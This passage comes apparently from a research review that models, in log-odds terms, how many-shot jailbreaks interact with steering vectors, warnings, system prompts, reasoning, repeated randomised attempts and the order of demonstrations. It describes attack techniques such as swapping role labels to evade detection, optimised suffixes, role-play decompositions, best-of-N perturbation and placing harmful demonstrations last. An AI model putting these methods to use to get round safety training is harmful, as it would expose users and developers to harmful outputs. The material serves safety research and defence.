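The extra term doesn't depend on the prompt. With weights of (1, 0.5) and the vector (2, −1), *w*·*d* is 1.5, so each unit of strength adds 1.5 to the log-odds whatever the user has written. Calling this number *a* and adding the evidence from *N* demonstrations, which grows more slowly than *N*, gives the full formula:

log-odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*).

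The prior *b* is the log-odds with no steering or demonstrations, *γ* is the evidence from the first demonstration, and *α* sets how quickly later ones lose force. These signs go with the ordinary sigmoid. (Some equations in the paper have the opposite signs because its appendix uses a mirror-image sigmoid.)

At the crossover point the log-odds are zero, so the evidence from the demonstrations must equal −(*a*·*m* + *b*). Solving for the number of demonstrations gives

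*N\** = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*)/*γ*]^(1/(1−*α*)).

If *a*·*m* + *b* is already zero or more, steering alone is enough and the crossover needs no demonstrations.

Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is −4, *γ* is 1 and *α* is 0.5. The exponent 1/(1−*α*) is then 2, so the crossover comes at 4² = 16 demonstrations without steering. It falls to 3² = 9 at *m* = +1 and rises to 5² = 25 at *m* = −1.

| Demonstrations | Probability at *m* = −1 | Probability at *m* = 0 | Probability at *m* = +1 |
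|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 9 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% |
| 25 | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Raising the vector's strength from 0 to 1 adds 3 percentage points when the prompt contains no demonstrations, but 23 points when it contains nine or sixteen. A developer who tested the vector only on prompts without demonstrations could miss the much larger effect.

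The exchange rate between steering and demonstrations isn't constant either. In this example, where the prior is −4, one unit of steering replaces seven demonstrations at the crossover. With a prior of −10, the same unit would replace 19, moving the crossover from 100 demonstrations to 81. Later demonstrations add less evidence, so it takes more of them to match a fixed amount of steering.

As with the power law, a small error in the exponent can have a large effect. With no steering, an *α* of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would double the crossover to 32.

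Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the model's prior and demonstrations as evidence. In the formula, neither *a*·*m* nor *b* depends on *N*, so steering could also be described as a separate cue of fixed strength. Both descriptions predict parallel log-odds curves, so we can't use a good fit to decide between them.

### Tests on personality questions

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, the view that morality is empty, and the view that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The answer that fitted the trait was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't match the trait just by repeating one word.

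For each question set, the researchers tested 25 prompt lengths, from zero to 128 demonstrations, at each of 33 steering strengths. They averaged the probability of the trait-matching answer over 100 random prompts for each combination. The main fits used 29 of the strengths, or 725 averages per model and question set, and had only four adjustable parameters: *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α*.

They then left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five sets. The formula did about as well on two other models of similar size.

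| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These are strong results for so few adjustable parameters, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Crossover forecasts that were all twice the true values would still correlate perfectly with them. Most of the steering strengths left out of the fit also lay between strengths used in it, which makes them easier to predict than strengths outside the tested range. Barua and colleagues' interaction test would be a more demanding check of additivity.

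Bigelow and colleagues also tested the formula on a larger model, other traits and a different task. The larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, adopted the traits after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the smaller models often needed, and the correlation was again 0.98. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science. In the different task, the demonstrations taught the model to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" when judging financial news. The model needed many more demonstrations to learn this, and the correlation was 0.96.

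Narcissism was harder to bring out than the other traits, whether by steering or by demonstrations. Small amounts of steering had less effect on it, and its crossover came later. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model has a weaker signal for this trait, which would make both methods less effective.

In another experiment, the researchers scaled steering vectors to the same length and found that those built from prompts containing demonstrations had a weaker effect than those built from single questions. If demonstrations push activations in the same direction as steering, the vectors built with demonstrations should have worked at least as well. The two methods may therefore have additive effects on behaviour without changing the activations in the same way.

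All of these tests measure a choice between a few fixed answers. They don't test whether a model will write instructions for a weapon, which safety training may suppress to a very different degree than saying "Yes" to a callous statement. The fits also describe averages over many prompts, not individual questions.

### When steering is too strong

The formula works only within a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the log-odds of the trait-matching answer changed roughly linearly with steering strength between −3 and +3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and +1.5 for the other two traits. With much stronger steering in either direction, the probability of that answer moved towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many demonstrations.

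*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a result from Taimeskhanov and colleagues that could explain this. Language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. After rescaling, a very large steering vector makes up almost all of the activation, so the output no longer depends on the prompt. In the personality tests, a model that gave the same answer to every question would match the trait exactly half the time. A result of 50% can therefore mean either that the model has reached the crossover or that steering has broken it.

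This limits how much a developer could rely on steering for protection. In the worked example, delaying the crossover until 256 demonstrations would take a steering strength of −12, and a real vector might stop working at a much smaller magnitude.

Tracking a single wording can also mislead a researcher about the effect of moderate steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified language model, that the total probability of words belonging to the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. But most individual words become more likely only up to a certain strength, then less likely as a few others come to dominate. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. The probability of one exact harmful reply could therefore fall while harmful replies as a whole become more common.

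The steering strength at which a word's probability peaks varies with the prompt, so the best strength for one prompt may be too high for another. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in longer answers. Stronger steering generally brought out more of the intended trait, but past some point the models followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently. Steering was also less reliable for narrowly specified behaviour than for broad traits.

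Some models hardly respond to steering. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect in phi-4-mini. They couldn't tell whether the model represents the traits non-linearly, barely represents them, or needs vectors built a different way.

### Steering once or throughout

In the personality tests, the vector stayed in place while the model read the demonstrations. Li and colleagues, who measured how firmly models hold beliefs about coin flips, also tested a vector that acted only briefly. They built it from the difference between records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, then added it once to the activations at the last few positions of a sixteen-flip record. In most cases, this changed the predicted next flip about as much as a real difference between two records would.

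The researchers followed the record with either sixteen new flips or a passage of similar length about a town library. The table shows the fraction of the original shift that remained.

| Model | Vector's effect after 16 new flips | Real record's effect after 16 new flips | Vector's effect after the library passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.05 to 0.12 | 0.42 | 1.56 to 1.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.00 to 1.07 |
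| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.59 to 0.60 |

In the two smaller models, sixteen new flips removed most of the vector's effect. The library passage left it in place, so the loss must have come from the new evidence rather than the extra text. Li and colleagues suggest that the passage strengthened the effect in Llama-3.1-8B by drawing attention away from the original flips. The new flips moved both models' predictions about as much as usual, so steering hadn't made the models more sensitive to them.

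The researchers propose that models judge evidence by rereading the text. If so, a model can reread a real record when new flips arrive, but it has no text to support a belief that the vector created. Qwen3.8-27B may behave differently because three quarters of its layers carry information forward in a running internal state. But it is also larger and newer than the other two models, and it was the only model in the experiment with this design, so the cause is uncertain.

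Li and colleagues also found that steering could change what a model predicted but not how much evidence it took to change the prediction. To try to make a belief firmer without changing its content, they took the difference between the activations for records of 64 flips and records of eight, and added it to the activations for the shorter records. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record still carried only as much weight as three to five new flips, compared with 17 for the long one.

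When the vector remained in place throughout, new flips did not remove the shift it caused in the log-odds, as the *a*·*m* term predicts. But the vector also weakened the response to those flips, which the formula doesn't allow. In Qwen3-8B, a measure of how strongly the prediction followed sixteen new flips fell from 0.67 to 0.10. If steering did the same to demonstrations of harmful behaviour, *γ* would have to vary with *m*, and the log-odds curves for different steering strengths would no longer be parallel.

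If these results carry over from coin experiments to refusals, a protective vector added once at the start of a conversation could lose its effect as harmful demonstrations accumulate. A vector applied throughout the conversation would keep working, but it might also make the model less responsive to legitimate examples.

### Side effects on refusal

Bigelow and colleagues' derivation assumes that different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, so steering one does not affect the others. But *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model towards sadness also changed its estimate of how much anger a story contained. A vector built for a harmless purpose can weaken safety training if it also affects refusal.

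In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that a developer might add to make a product more useful. One made models more willing to answer, and another made them write in JSON, a standard data format. The researchers built both from harmless data. Without a jailbreak, the willingness vector raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%.

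The benefit was much smaller than the harm. Llama-3-8B refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering, and the willingness vector lowered this to zero.

The rise from 2% to 38.5% is a shift of about 3.4 in log-odds. With the *γ* and *α* of the worked example, a shift of that size would move the crossover from about 15 demonstrations to less than one. This is only an illustration, because Xiong and colleagues did not test many-shot prompts and the rates are averages over different requests.

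They explain the effect in almost the same terms as the formula. Suppose a model refuses when a weighted sum of its activations, which measures how harmful a request seems, exceeds a threshold. Adding a steering vector changes that sum by the vector's strength multiplied by its overlap with the weights, whether or not the developer intended to affect refusal.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured this overlap in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They found each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. They used cosine similarity to compare this direction with vectors for traits such as self-awareness and sycophancy. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

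Depending on the trait, steering raised jailbreak success rates by up to 57 percentage points or lowered them by up to 50. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction generally made jailbreaks more successful. For one type of jailbreak, cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in success between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest.

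The vectors also affected harmless requests. One that pointed towards refusal made jailbreaks less successful but also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. A developer who tested such a vector only against jailbreaks would miss these extra refusals.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested whether the overlap caused the changes in safety by removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only about 15% to 25%. The overlap therefore predicts the changes in safety well but accounts for only a small part of them. Refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers may restore some of what the researchers removed.

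Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead used optimisation to look for the harmful part of each vector. They search for a single direction whose removal restores refusals, preserves the intended effect and doesn't cause extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives average success rates across seven attack conditions and three steered traits.

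| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction eliminated most or all of the added risk, and the vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their intended effect on average. The method also worked against three kinds of attack that the researchers had not used in the optimisation. At least for these traits and models, a vector can therefore keep its intended effect without most of the damage to refusal.

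The simple *a*·*m* term also clearly fails in some of their results. If steering shifts the log-odds in proportion to its strength, reversing the vector should reverse its effect on safety. This roughly happened in Qwen2.5-7B, where one automated attack succeeded 19.6 percentage points more often at a strength of +1.5 and 17.1 points less often at −1.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack succeeded more often at both strengths, by 29.9 points at +1.5 and 23.6 points at −1.5. At +0.5 and −0.5, its success rate rose by less than one point, so testing only weak steering would have missed the problem.

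## Do jailbreak wording and warnings add to demonstrations as separate cues?

A steering vector of moderate strength adds a roughly fixed amount to the log-odds of a behaviour. If wording works the same way, a role-play instruction or a warning should shift the log-odds by the same amount whether the prompt contains no demonstrations or two hundred. Anil and colleagues tested several combinations of wording and demonstrations in 2024, and researchers have since studied safety prompts, conflicting instructions and longer reasoning.

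### Attacks combined with demonstrations

A developer could try to detect many-shot prompts by their long runs of user and assistant labels. To test whether an attacker could evade this, Anil and colleagues swapped the two labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". In tests with demonstrations of insults, these changes shifted the intercept of the power law but barely affected its slope. If anything, they made the attack stronger, perhaps because safety training had mostly used the standard labels.

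This resembles the cue model's prediction for framing, but only approximately. Parallel lines on logarithmic axes mean that one negative log-likelihood is a constant multiple of the other, whereas the cue model predicts a constant shift in log-odds, which for a rare answer means a constant difference between them. The values in this experiment ran only from roughly 120 to 140, too narrow a range to distinguish a constant multiple from a constant difference. A 5% gap, for example, would be 6 units at 120 and 7 at 140.

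The researchers also added a second jailbreak, wording that sets the model's helpfulness against its safety training. On questions about illegal and regulated goods, it made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length. This would happen if the effects of the two attacks add, but most other rules for combining two attacks that each work alone predict it too. The wording also appeared in every demonstration, so longer prompts contained more of it, and the experiment didn't test it as a single fixed cue.

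An optimised suffix, a string of text that an algorithm selects to make compliance more likely, gave a different result. The researchers optimised one for prompts without demonstrations, then added it to every demonstration and to the final question. It had a large effect with no demonstrations and a much smaller one with many, which simple addition does not predict.

Anil and colleagues suspected that the suffix worked only at certain positions in the text. They optimised a new suffix on prompts with ten demonstrations and added it only to the final question. Its effect no longer depended strongly on the number of demonstrations. This fits their explanation, but they changed both the optimisation and the placement, so either change could account for the result.

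### Which scale should add?

The suffix's effect may also appear to fade partly because of the measure used. The table shows a cue that always adds 2.3 to the log-odds of compliance.

| Probability before the cue | Probability after | Fall in negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3 |
| 9.1% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 0.6 |
| 90.9% | 99.0% | 0.09 |

If demonstrations had already made compliance likely, the suffix could add the same amount to the log-odds as it otherwise would and still barely change the negative log-likelihood. The published curve measures the probability of whole replies, so we can't tell from it how likely compliance already was.

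Percentage points can make additive cues appear to interact. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) separates role-play attacks into a scenario, a persona and a suffix, and tests the combinations on four models. Without the persona, the scenario and suffix together raised harmful compliance by 35 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. With the persona, they fell 9 points short of the sum. (Both figures depend heavily on how one classifies unclear responses, and in the worst case either could change sign.)

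Adding log-odds can make the scenario and the suffix appear to reinforce each other at first, then interfere when the persona is added. This happens if, for example, a model starts at log-odds of −4.6, the scenario and the suffix each add 3, and the persona adds 2.

| Components | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| Scenario only | 16.8% | 59.9% |
| Suffix only | 16.8% | 59.9% |
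| Both | 80.2% | 96.8% |
| Joint effect minus the sum of separate effects | +48 points | −16 points |

In this example, no component changes the effect of any other on the log-odds.

A change of scale can't remove an interaction, though, if a cue makes a model safer with one system prompt and less safe with another, because the cue's effect then has opposite signs on any scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They compared a role prompt, which describes the model as a safe assistant, with a task prompt, which gives it the task of responding safely. They then added three examples of refusals to each prompt and attacked the models with six kinds of jailbreak. The table shows how the examples changed the rate of safe answers on one set of harmful requests, and the equivalent changes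 in log-odds.

| Model | Role prompt, points | Task prompt, points | Role prompt, log-odds | Task prompt, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +4.5 | −13.6 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +3.9 | −3.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | +2.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.9 | −10.7 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | −13.2 | −15.9 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

For Qwen3-8B, the examples seem to do over five times as much damage with the task prompt, but the difference almost disappears when measured in log-odds. For Qwen-7B-Chat and Pangu, however, the effects go in opposite directions, so simply adding them fails.

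Wang and colleagues conclude that examples reinforce a role but distract from a task. They tested only one wording of each prompt, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. Averaged over their four test sets, the refusal examples lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.9 points with the role prompt and 4.0 points with the task prompt.

### Why did a warning work so much better than refusals?

Anil and colleagues tested two defences against prompts with up to 205 harmful demonstrations. One put 20 examples of refusals before the demonstrations. The other put a written warning before the demonstrations and a short reminder after the final question. At 205 demonstrations, the refusals lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 54%, while the warning and reminder lowered it to 2%. The refusals cut the odds of a harmful answer by a quarter (a shift of −0.3 in log-odds), and the warning and reminder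 divided them by about 77 (−4.3).

The refusals had about the effect one might expect, but the warning's effect is harder to explain. On the deception questions, each harmful demonstration beyond the first hundred or so added only about 0.01 to the log-odds, so 20 refusals of equal strength would subtract about 0.2.

A reliability model would have to count the warning as much evidence as about 300 of those refusals. This is possible, because text that reminds an assistant of its principles may rarely come before a harmful answer, which would make it strong evidence that a safe answer should follow. Post-training also rewards models for following instructions. Twenty refusals of other questions provide largely overlapping evidence, and each is only indirect evidence about the next answer.

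But a weight chosen to fit one result explains that result only if it also predicts others. If the warning always subtracts 4.3, it should lower the success rate at eight demonstrations from about 0.6% to below 0.01%. Anil and colleagues used 256 questions, which is far too few to detect such a low rate by counting answers, though log-probabilities could reveal it.

If the cues add, enough further demonstrations would also cancel the warning. The log-odds on the deception questions rose by 0.6 per doubling between 64 and 128 demonstrations, and by about 1.4 per doubling between 128 and 205. If growth continued at the faster rate, the success rate would return to 61% at about 2,000 demonstrations. At the slower rate, it would take about 30,000.

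Position could account for much of the gap, because only the warning also appeared at the end of the prompt. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tests this by moving a single refusal example around a prompt with 32 harmful demonstrations. Without the refusal example, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.5% of the time.

| Position of the refusal example | Attack success rate | Shift in log-odds |
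|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.0% | −0.2 |
| Middle | 42.5% | −0.9 |
| End, after the harmful question | 4.2% | −3.7 |

One refusal placed at the end had nearly as large an effect as the warning had on Claude 2.0. Llama still answered ordinary questions that came before the refusal, as its score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8. Putting the warning only at the start, or the 20 refusals only at the end, would show more directly how much position matters.

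### Instructions with priority

Developers often put warnings in the system prompt, which contains their instructions to the model, and train models to follow it when it conflicts with the user's instructions. In the cue model, this priority would be a higher weight on anything in the system prompt. The evidence suggests that this weight varies too much to be a single number.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models harmless instructions that conflicted, such as different ways to capitalise the names in a file. They kept each instruction's wording fixed and changed only how it reached the model. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either one. When the instructions came in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

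Putting an instruction in the system prompt did not reliably protect it. Laddha and colleagues sent the same policy at the start of the conversation, either as a system message or as labelled text in a user message. In tasks that involved using tools or writing files, models followed the policy less often when it was a system message. This held for every model, with and without reasoning, and the difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

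The same experiment tested whether each source of instructions has a fixed strength. If it did, results from conflicts between two sources would be enough to predict which source wins among three or five. Laddha and colleagues found that adding a strength for each source improved predictions in 10 of 14 tests with Qwen 3.5 models and for both GPT-OSS models, but in only 3 of 10 tests with Qwen 3. Adding whether each instruction came before or after the task improved predictions in every case. A model of override may likewise need to include a warning's position as well as its content.

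*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also finds large differences between models. Of the eight it tests, some favour the system prompt, some favour the user, and some treat them about equally. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its activations still contained a linear signal of which side it would follow. Steering along that signal raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The steering experiment covered only four conflicts, all about things like format and style, so the result may not apply to safety.

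Training can make a model give the system prompt more weight. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B on cases where two instructions set incompatible goals, a kind of conflict missing from existing training sets. Both models became better at following the higher-priority instruction in tasks they had not trained on, and their average performance on tasks without conflicts barely changed. How strongly a warning affects one model is therefore poor evidence of how strongly it will affect the next version.

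### Reasoning as a counter-cue

Reasoning before answering might also protect a model by giving it a chance to notice what the demonstrations are doing. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They gave the models arithmetic problems, told them to ignore a marked passage, and filled that passage with demonstrations of wrong answers. The attack's success rate usually fell as the models used more computation for reasoning, and in many cases it approached zero.

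The results were less clear for harmful requests. Some attacks used wording that made it debatable whether an answer broke the rules, and more reasoning did not steadily reduce their success. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more carefully with more time but can't remove loopholes from a vague one.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, studied requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from different parts of a long text. More reasoning effort reduced the attack success rate on GPT-OSS-120B by over 50 percentage points. But models with stronger general reasoning were not reliably safer, and many of them combined the information correctly but failed to refuse. In the jailbreak tests of Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered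 safely less often with reasoning (52%) than without it (76%).

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning adds a fixed amount of robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when an attack resembles the model's training data, and reports that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust. If this also holds in log-odds, reasoning and training interact, so a researcher can't add their separate effects. Reasoning may work more by changing how the model weighs existing cues than by adding another cue.

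### Repeated tries are not accumulated evidence

Repeating an attack can make it more likely to succeed even if the model never becomes more willing to comply. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models the same harmful requests up to 10,000 times with small random changes, such as altered capitalisation. They counted a request as a success if any reply was harmful. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 0.6% with a single unaltered attempt to 78% with up to 10,000 altered ones.

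The negative logarithm of the success rate roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts. The researchers used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rates at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The curve resembles the one for many-shot prompts, but each attempt was a separate conversation, so the model could not learn from earlier attempts. Chance played a large part in the successes, since only about 30% of the replies were harmful when the researchers sent successful text prompts again.

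If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls exponentially as *N* grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirms that individual requests follow this exponential rule, while their average follows a power law. The difference comes from the mix of easy and hard requests. Suppose there are three requests, with success probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per attempt.

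| Attempts | Easy request | Medium request | Hard request | Average | Negative log of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.30 |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1.0% | 25% | 1.38 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 100% | nearly 100% | 63% | 88% | 0.13 |

The last column falls by a factor of about 2.4 from one attempt to ten, and by 2.5 from ten to 100, which is close to a power law. It then falls by a factor of 4.2, because only the hard request is left and the column follows that request's exponential curve.

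*Escaping Alignment*, published in September 2026, develops this idea with a physical model. Each request has a barrier that an attempt must cross, and barrier heights vary between requests. The model has five fitted numbers and no belief updating. Using up to 100 variations of each request, it forecast success after 10,000 more accurately than a power law did. The measured exponent also kept changing, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. The experiments used open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added random noise to the models' numerical input instead of changing the text.

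Averaging over easy and hard questions could also shape many-shot curves, so a power law in the number of demonstrations isn't by itself evidence of belief updating. But whatever the mix of difficulties, the success rate of a single attempt can rise with the number of demonstrations only if they change the probability of a harmful answer to at least some of the questions. Researchers can separate the two effects by measuring each question's single-attempt probability of a harmful answer.

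Attackers can also combine demonstrations with repeated, randomly altered requests. When Hughes and colleagues added 100 demonstrations to their requests, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. When success is rare, a 22-fold drop in attempts corresponds to a rise of about 3.1 in the log-odds of success per attempt. On single attempts without random changes, the demonstrations raised the success rate from 0.6% to 6.3%, a log-odds increase of about 2.4. The two estimates are fairly close, given that the 0.6% comes from one success in 159 requests.

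## Does it matter what the demonstrations show, and in what order?

Most of the curves so far are based on the number of demonstrations, regardless of their content. To test whether content matters, Dai and Patel mixed harmful demonstrations, in which the assistant answers a harmful request, with harmless ones, in which it answers an ordinary request. The assistant complies in both, so the two kinds should have the same effect if the model learns only to comply from the prompt.

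### Harmless answers among harmful ones

Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses:

- Total count: only the total number of demonstrations matters, because they all teach a general rule of compliance.
- Harmful count: only the harmful demonstrations matter, because the model already answers ordinary requests and learns nothing from seeing more of them.
- Joint count: both kinds matter, and harmless demonstrations either raise compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

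A reliability-weighted cue model predicts the harmful-count hypothesis, because a safe assistant and a harmful one would both answer an ordinary question.

The researchers used the four models and 1,404 harmful requests described earlier, with two random selections of demonstrations per request. At each prompt length, they set the harmful share of the demonstrations at zero, a quarter, a half, three quarters or all. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share and varied significantly with it at every prompt length, so the total number of demonstrations was not all that mattered. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance barely changed with the harmful share, and when the harmless demonstrations were rewritten versions of harmful requests, it did not vary significantly at any length.

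To separate the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted the formula

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(*N*ₕ + 1) + β₂ log(*N*ᵦ + 1).

Here *N*ₕ is the number of harmful demonstrations and *N*ᵦ is the number of harmless ones. The coefficient β₂ is zero if only harmful demonstrations matter, negative if harmless ones dilute their effect, and positive if harmless ones amplify it. The last column of the table converts β₂ into the effect of adding 31 harmless demonstrations.

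| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Change in the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.18 | −46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.20 | −50% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.01 (not significant) | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.03 | +12% |

Only OLMo fits the harmful-count hypothesis, and its result also depends on the training stage, since an earlier version showed amplification. The effect in GPT-OSS-20B could be noise, because the test appears to treat about 42,000 outputs as independent even though they all come from the same 1,404 requests.

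The cue model can account for dilution by giving harmless demonstrations a negative weight, as *Posterior Reweighting* does in its formula. A negative weight is plausible because a demonstration includes a question as well as an answer, and ordinary questions may be more typical of conversations with a safe assistant. Dai and Patel similarly suggest that harmless examples reinforce the model's role as a helpful and harmless assistant.

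Results in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* show dilution in newer models too. Attacks on Gemini 3.5 succeeded 37.6% of the time with four harmful text demonstrations, and the rate fell to 30.1% when four harmless ones were added. This shift of −0.33 in log-odds is almost exactly what Gemma-4-31B's coefficient would predict for four harmless demonstrations. GPT-5.4's rate barely changed, from 29.2% to 28.6%. The comparison is loose because the paper's framework also counts refusals as evidence for safe behaviour.

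Enough harmless demonstrations can more than cancel the effect of the harmful ones. When Dai and Patel gave Llama-3.1-8B a random mixture of 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, it complied with 15.8% of the requests, less than half its rate with no demonstrations.

### The last demonstrations count most

If a model simply added up the evidence from each demonstration, their order wouldn't matter. Dai and Patel tested whether it does by arranging 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five ways. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, just before the final request. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Moving the harmful demonstrations from first to last raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. In GPT-OSS-20B,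 order changed compliance by at most two points.

The forgetting model that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips can reproduce this ranking. Suppose each new demonstration reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%. Out of 64 demonstrations, the last 32 then hold 97% of the total weight, every second one holds about half in total, the middle 32 hold 18%, and the first 32 hold 3%. But with a discount this strong, compliance would level off after about 30 demonstrations, and Claude 2.0's kept rising beyond 100. A discount that is steep for recent demonstrations and shallow for distant ones might fit both results.

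*Posterior Reweighting* concludes that success depends on the accumulated evidence and not on when it appears, because success rose in the same way when the demonstrations were spread over several turns. Spreading them out did make some difference, since eight text demonstrations gave a success rate of 53.1% in one turn and 47.1% over several. The experiment also didn't change the order of the demonstrations.

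A language model can counteract its own recency bias. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three small base models learn to label sentences from up to twelve examples. In one of the models, about two dozen attention heads suppress whichever label came last. Without these heads, the model favoured the most recent label. A model's recency bias may therefore depend on the balance between opposing parts of the network, which could differ between models and tasks.

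When the order of the examples carries no information, both order effects and the drifting predictions that Falck and colleagues found show that in-context learning isn't exactly Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept this in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, but argue that the departure may reduce accuracy only slightly. They measure the loss in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. After 256 binary observations, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were on average only 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian ones.

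A small increase in prediction error, measured in bits, can correspond to a large difference in safety. With 16 harmful demonstrations out of 64, Gemma-4-31B complied 51% of the time when the harmful ones came last and as little as 22% in other orders. By Chlon and colleagues' formula, using one of these two orders instead of averaging their predictions would add only about 0.07 bits of error, if the average were correct. Favoring recent demonstrations may not be a mistake in a conversation, where the latest turns are often the best evidence of what the user wants next.

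The dilution tests put the harmless demonstrations first, where they have the least influence, so the coefficients may understate how much dilution a different order would produce.

### Copying a format without complying

A model could learn the style of the demonstrations without learning to comply. To measure the two separately, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with either the neutral label "Answer:" or a cheerful offer to help, and checked whether the model copied that opening.

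When half the demonstrations were harmful, Llama-3.1-8B began 87% of its refusals with the neutral label. When only a quarter were harmful, it complied about ten percentage points less often than with no demonstrations but still copied the label almost every time. Gemma-4-31B copied the offer to help in 52% of its compliant answers and 0.1% of its refusals.

A single measure of how closely a model follows the prompt can't describe both results. For Llama, format and compliance could be two separate sums of log-odds that weight the same demonstrations differently. Gemma needs an additional rule, because a refusal seems to stop it from copying the format at all.

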